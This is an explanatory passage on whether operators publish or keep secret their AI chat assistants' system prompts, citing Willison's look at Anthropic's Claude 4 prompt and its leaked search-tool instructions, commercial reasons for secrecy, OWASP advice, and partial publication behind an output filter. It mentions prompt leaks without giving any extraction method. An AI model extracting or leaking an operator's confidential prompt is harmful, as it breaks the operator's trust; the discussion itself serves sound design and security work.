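Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its chat assistants. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) praised this openness and described the prompts as a kind of unofficial manual. He was disappointed that Anthropic had left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which had leaked anyway. Such leaks can help users. Willison used the leaked instructions for the search tool, which alone came to 6,471 tokens, to explain when Claude searches and how many searches it may run.

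Many operators have commercial reasons to keep their system prompts secret. Pape and colleagues compare a system prompt to the source code of a software product and say that companies invest considerable resources in good prompts.

These concerns are compatible with OWASP's advice, which is mainly about security. Anthropic has less to lose by publishing a prompt than a small developer does, because a competitor who copies the prompt still doesn't have Claude.

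An operator can also publish part of the prompt and protect the rest. For example, a shop could publish its refund rules, which customers need to know, and keep only its method for choosing discounts confidential. The output filter would then have less text to protect, and it would no longer stop the assistant from answering questions about refunds.
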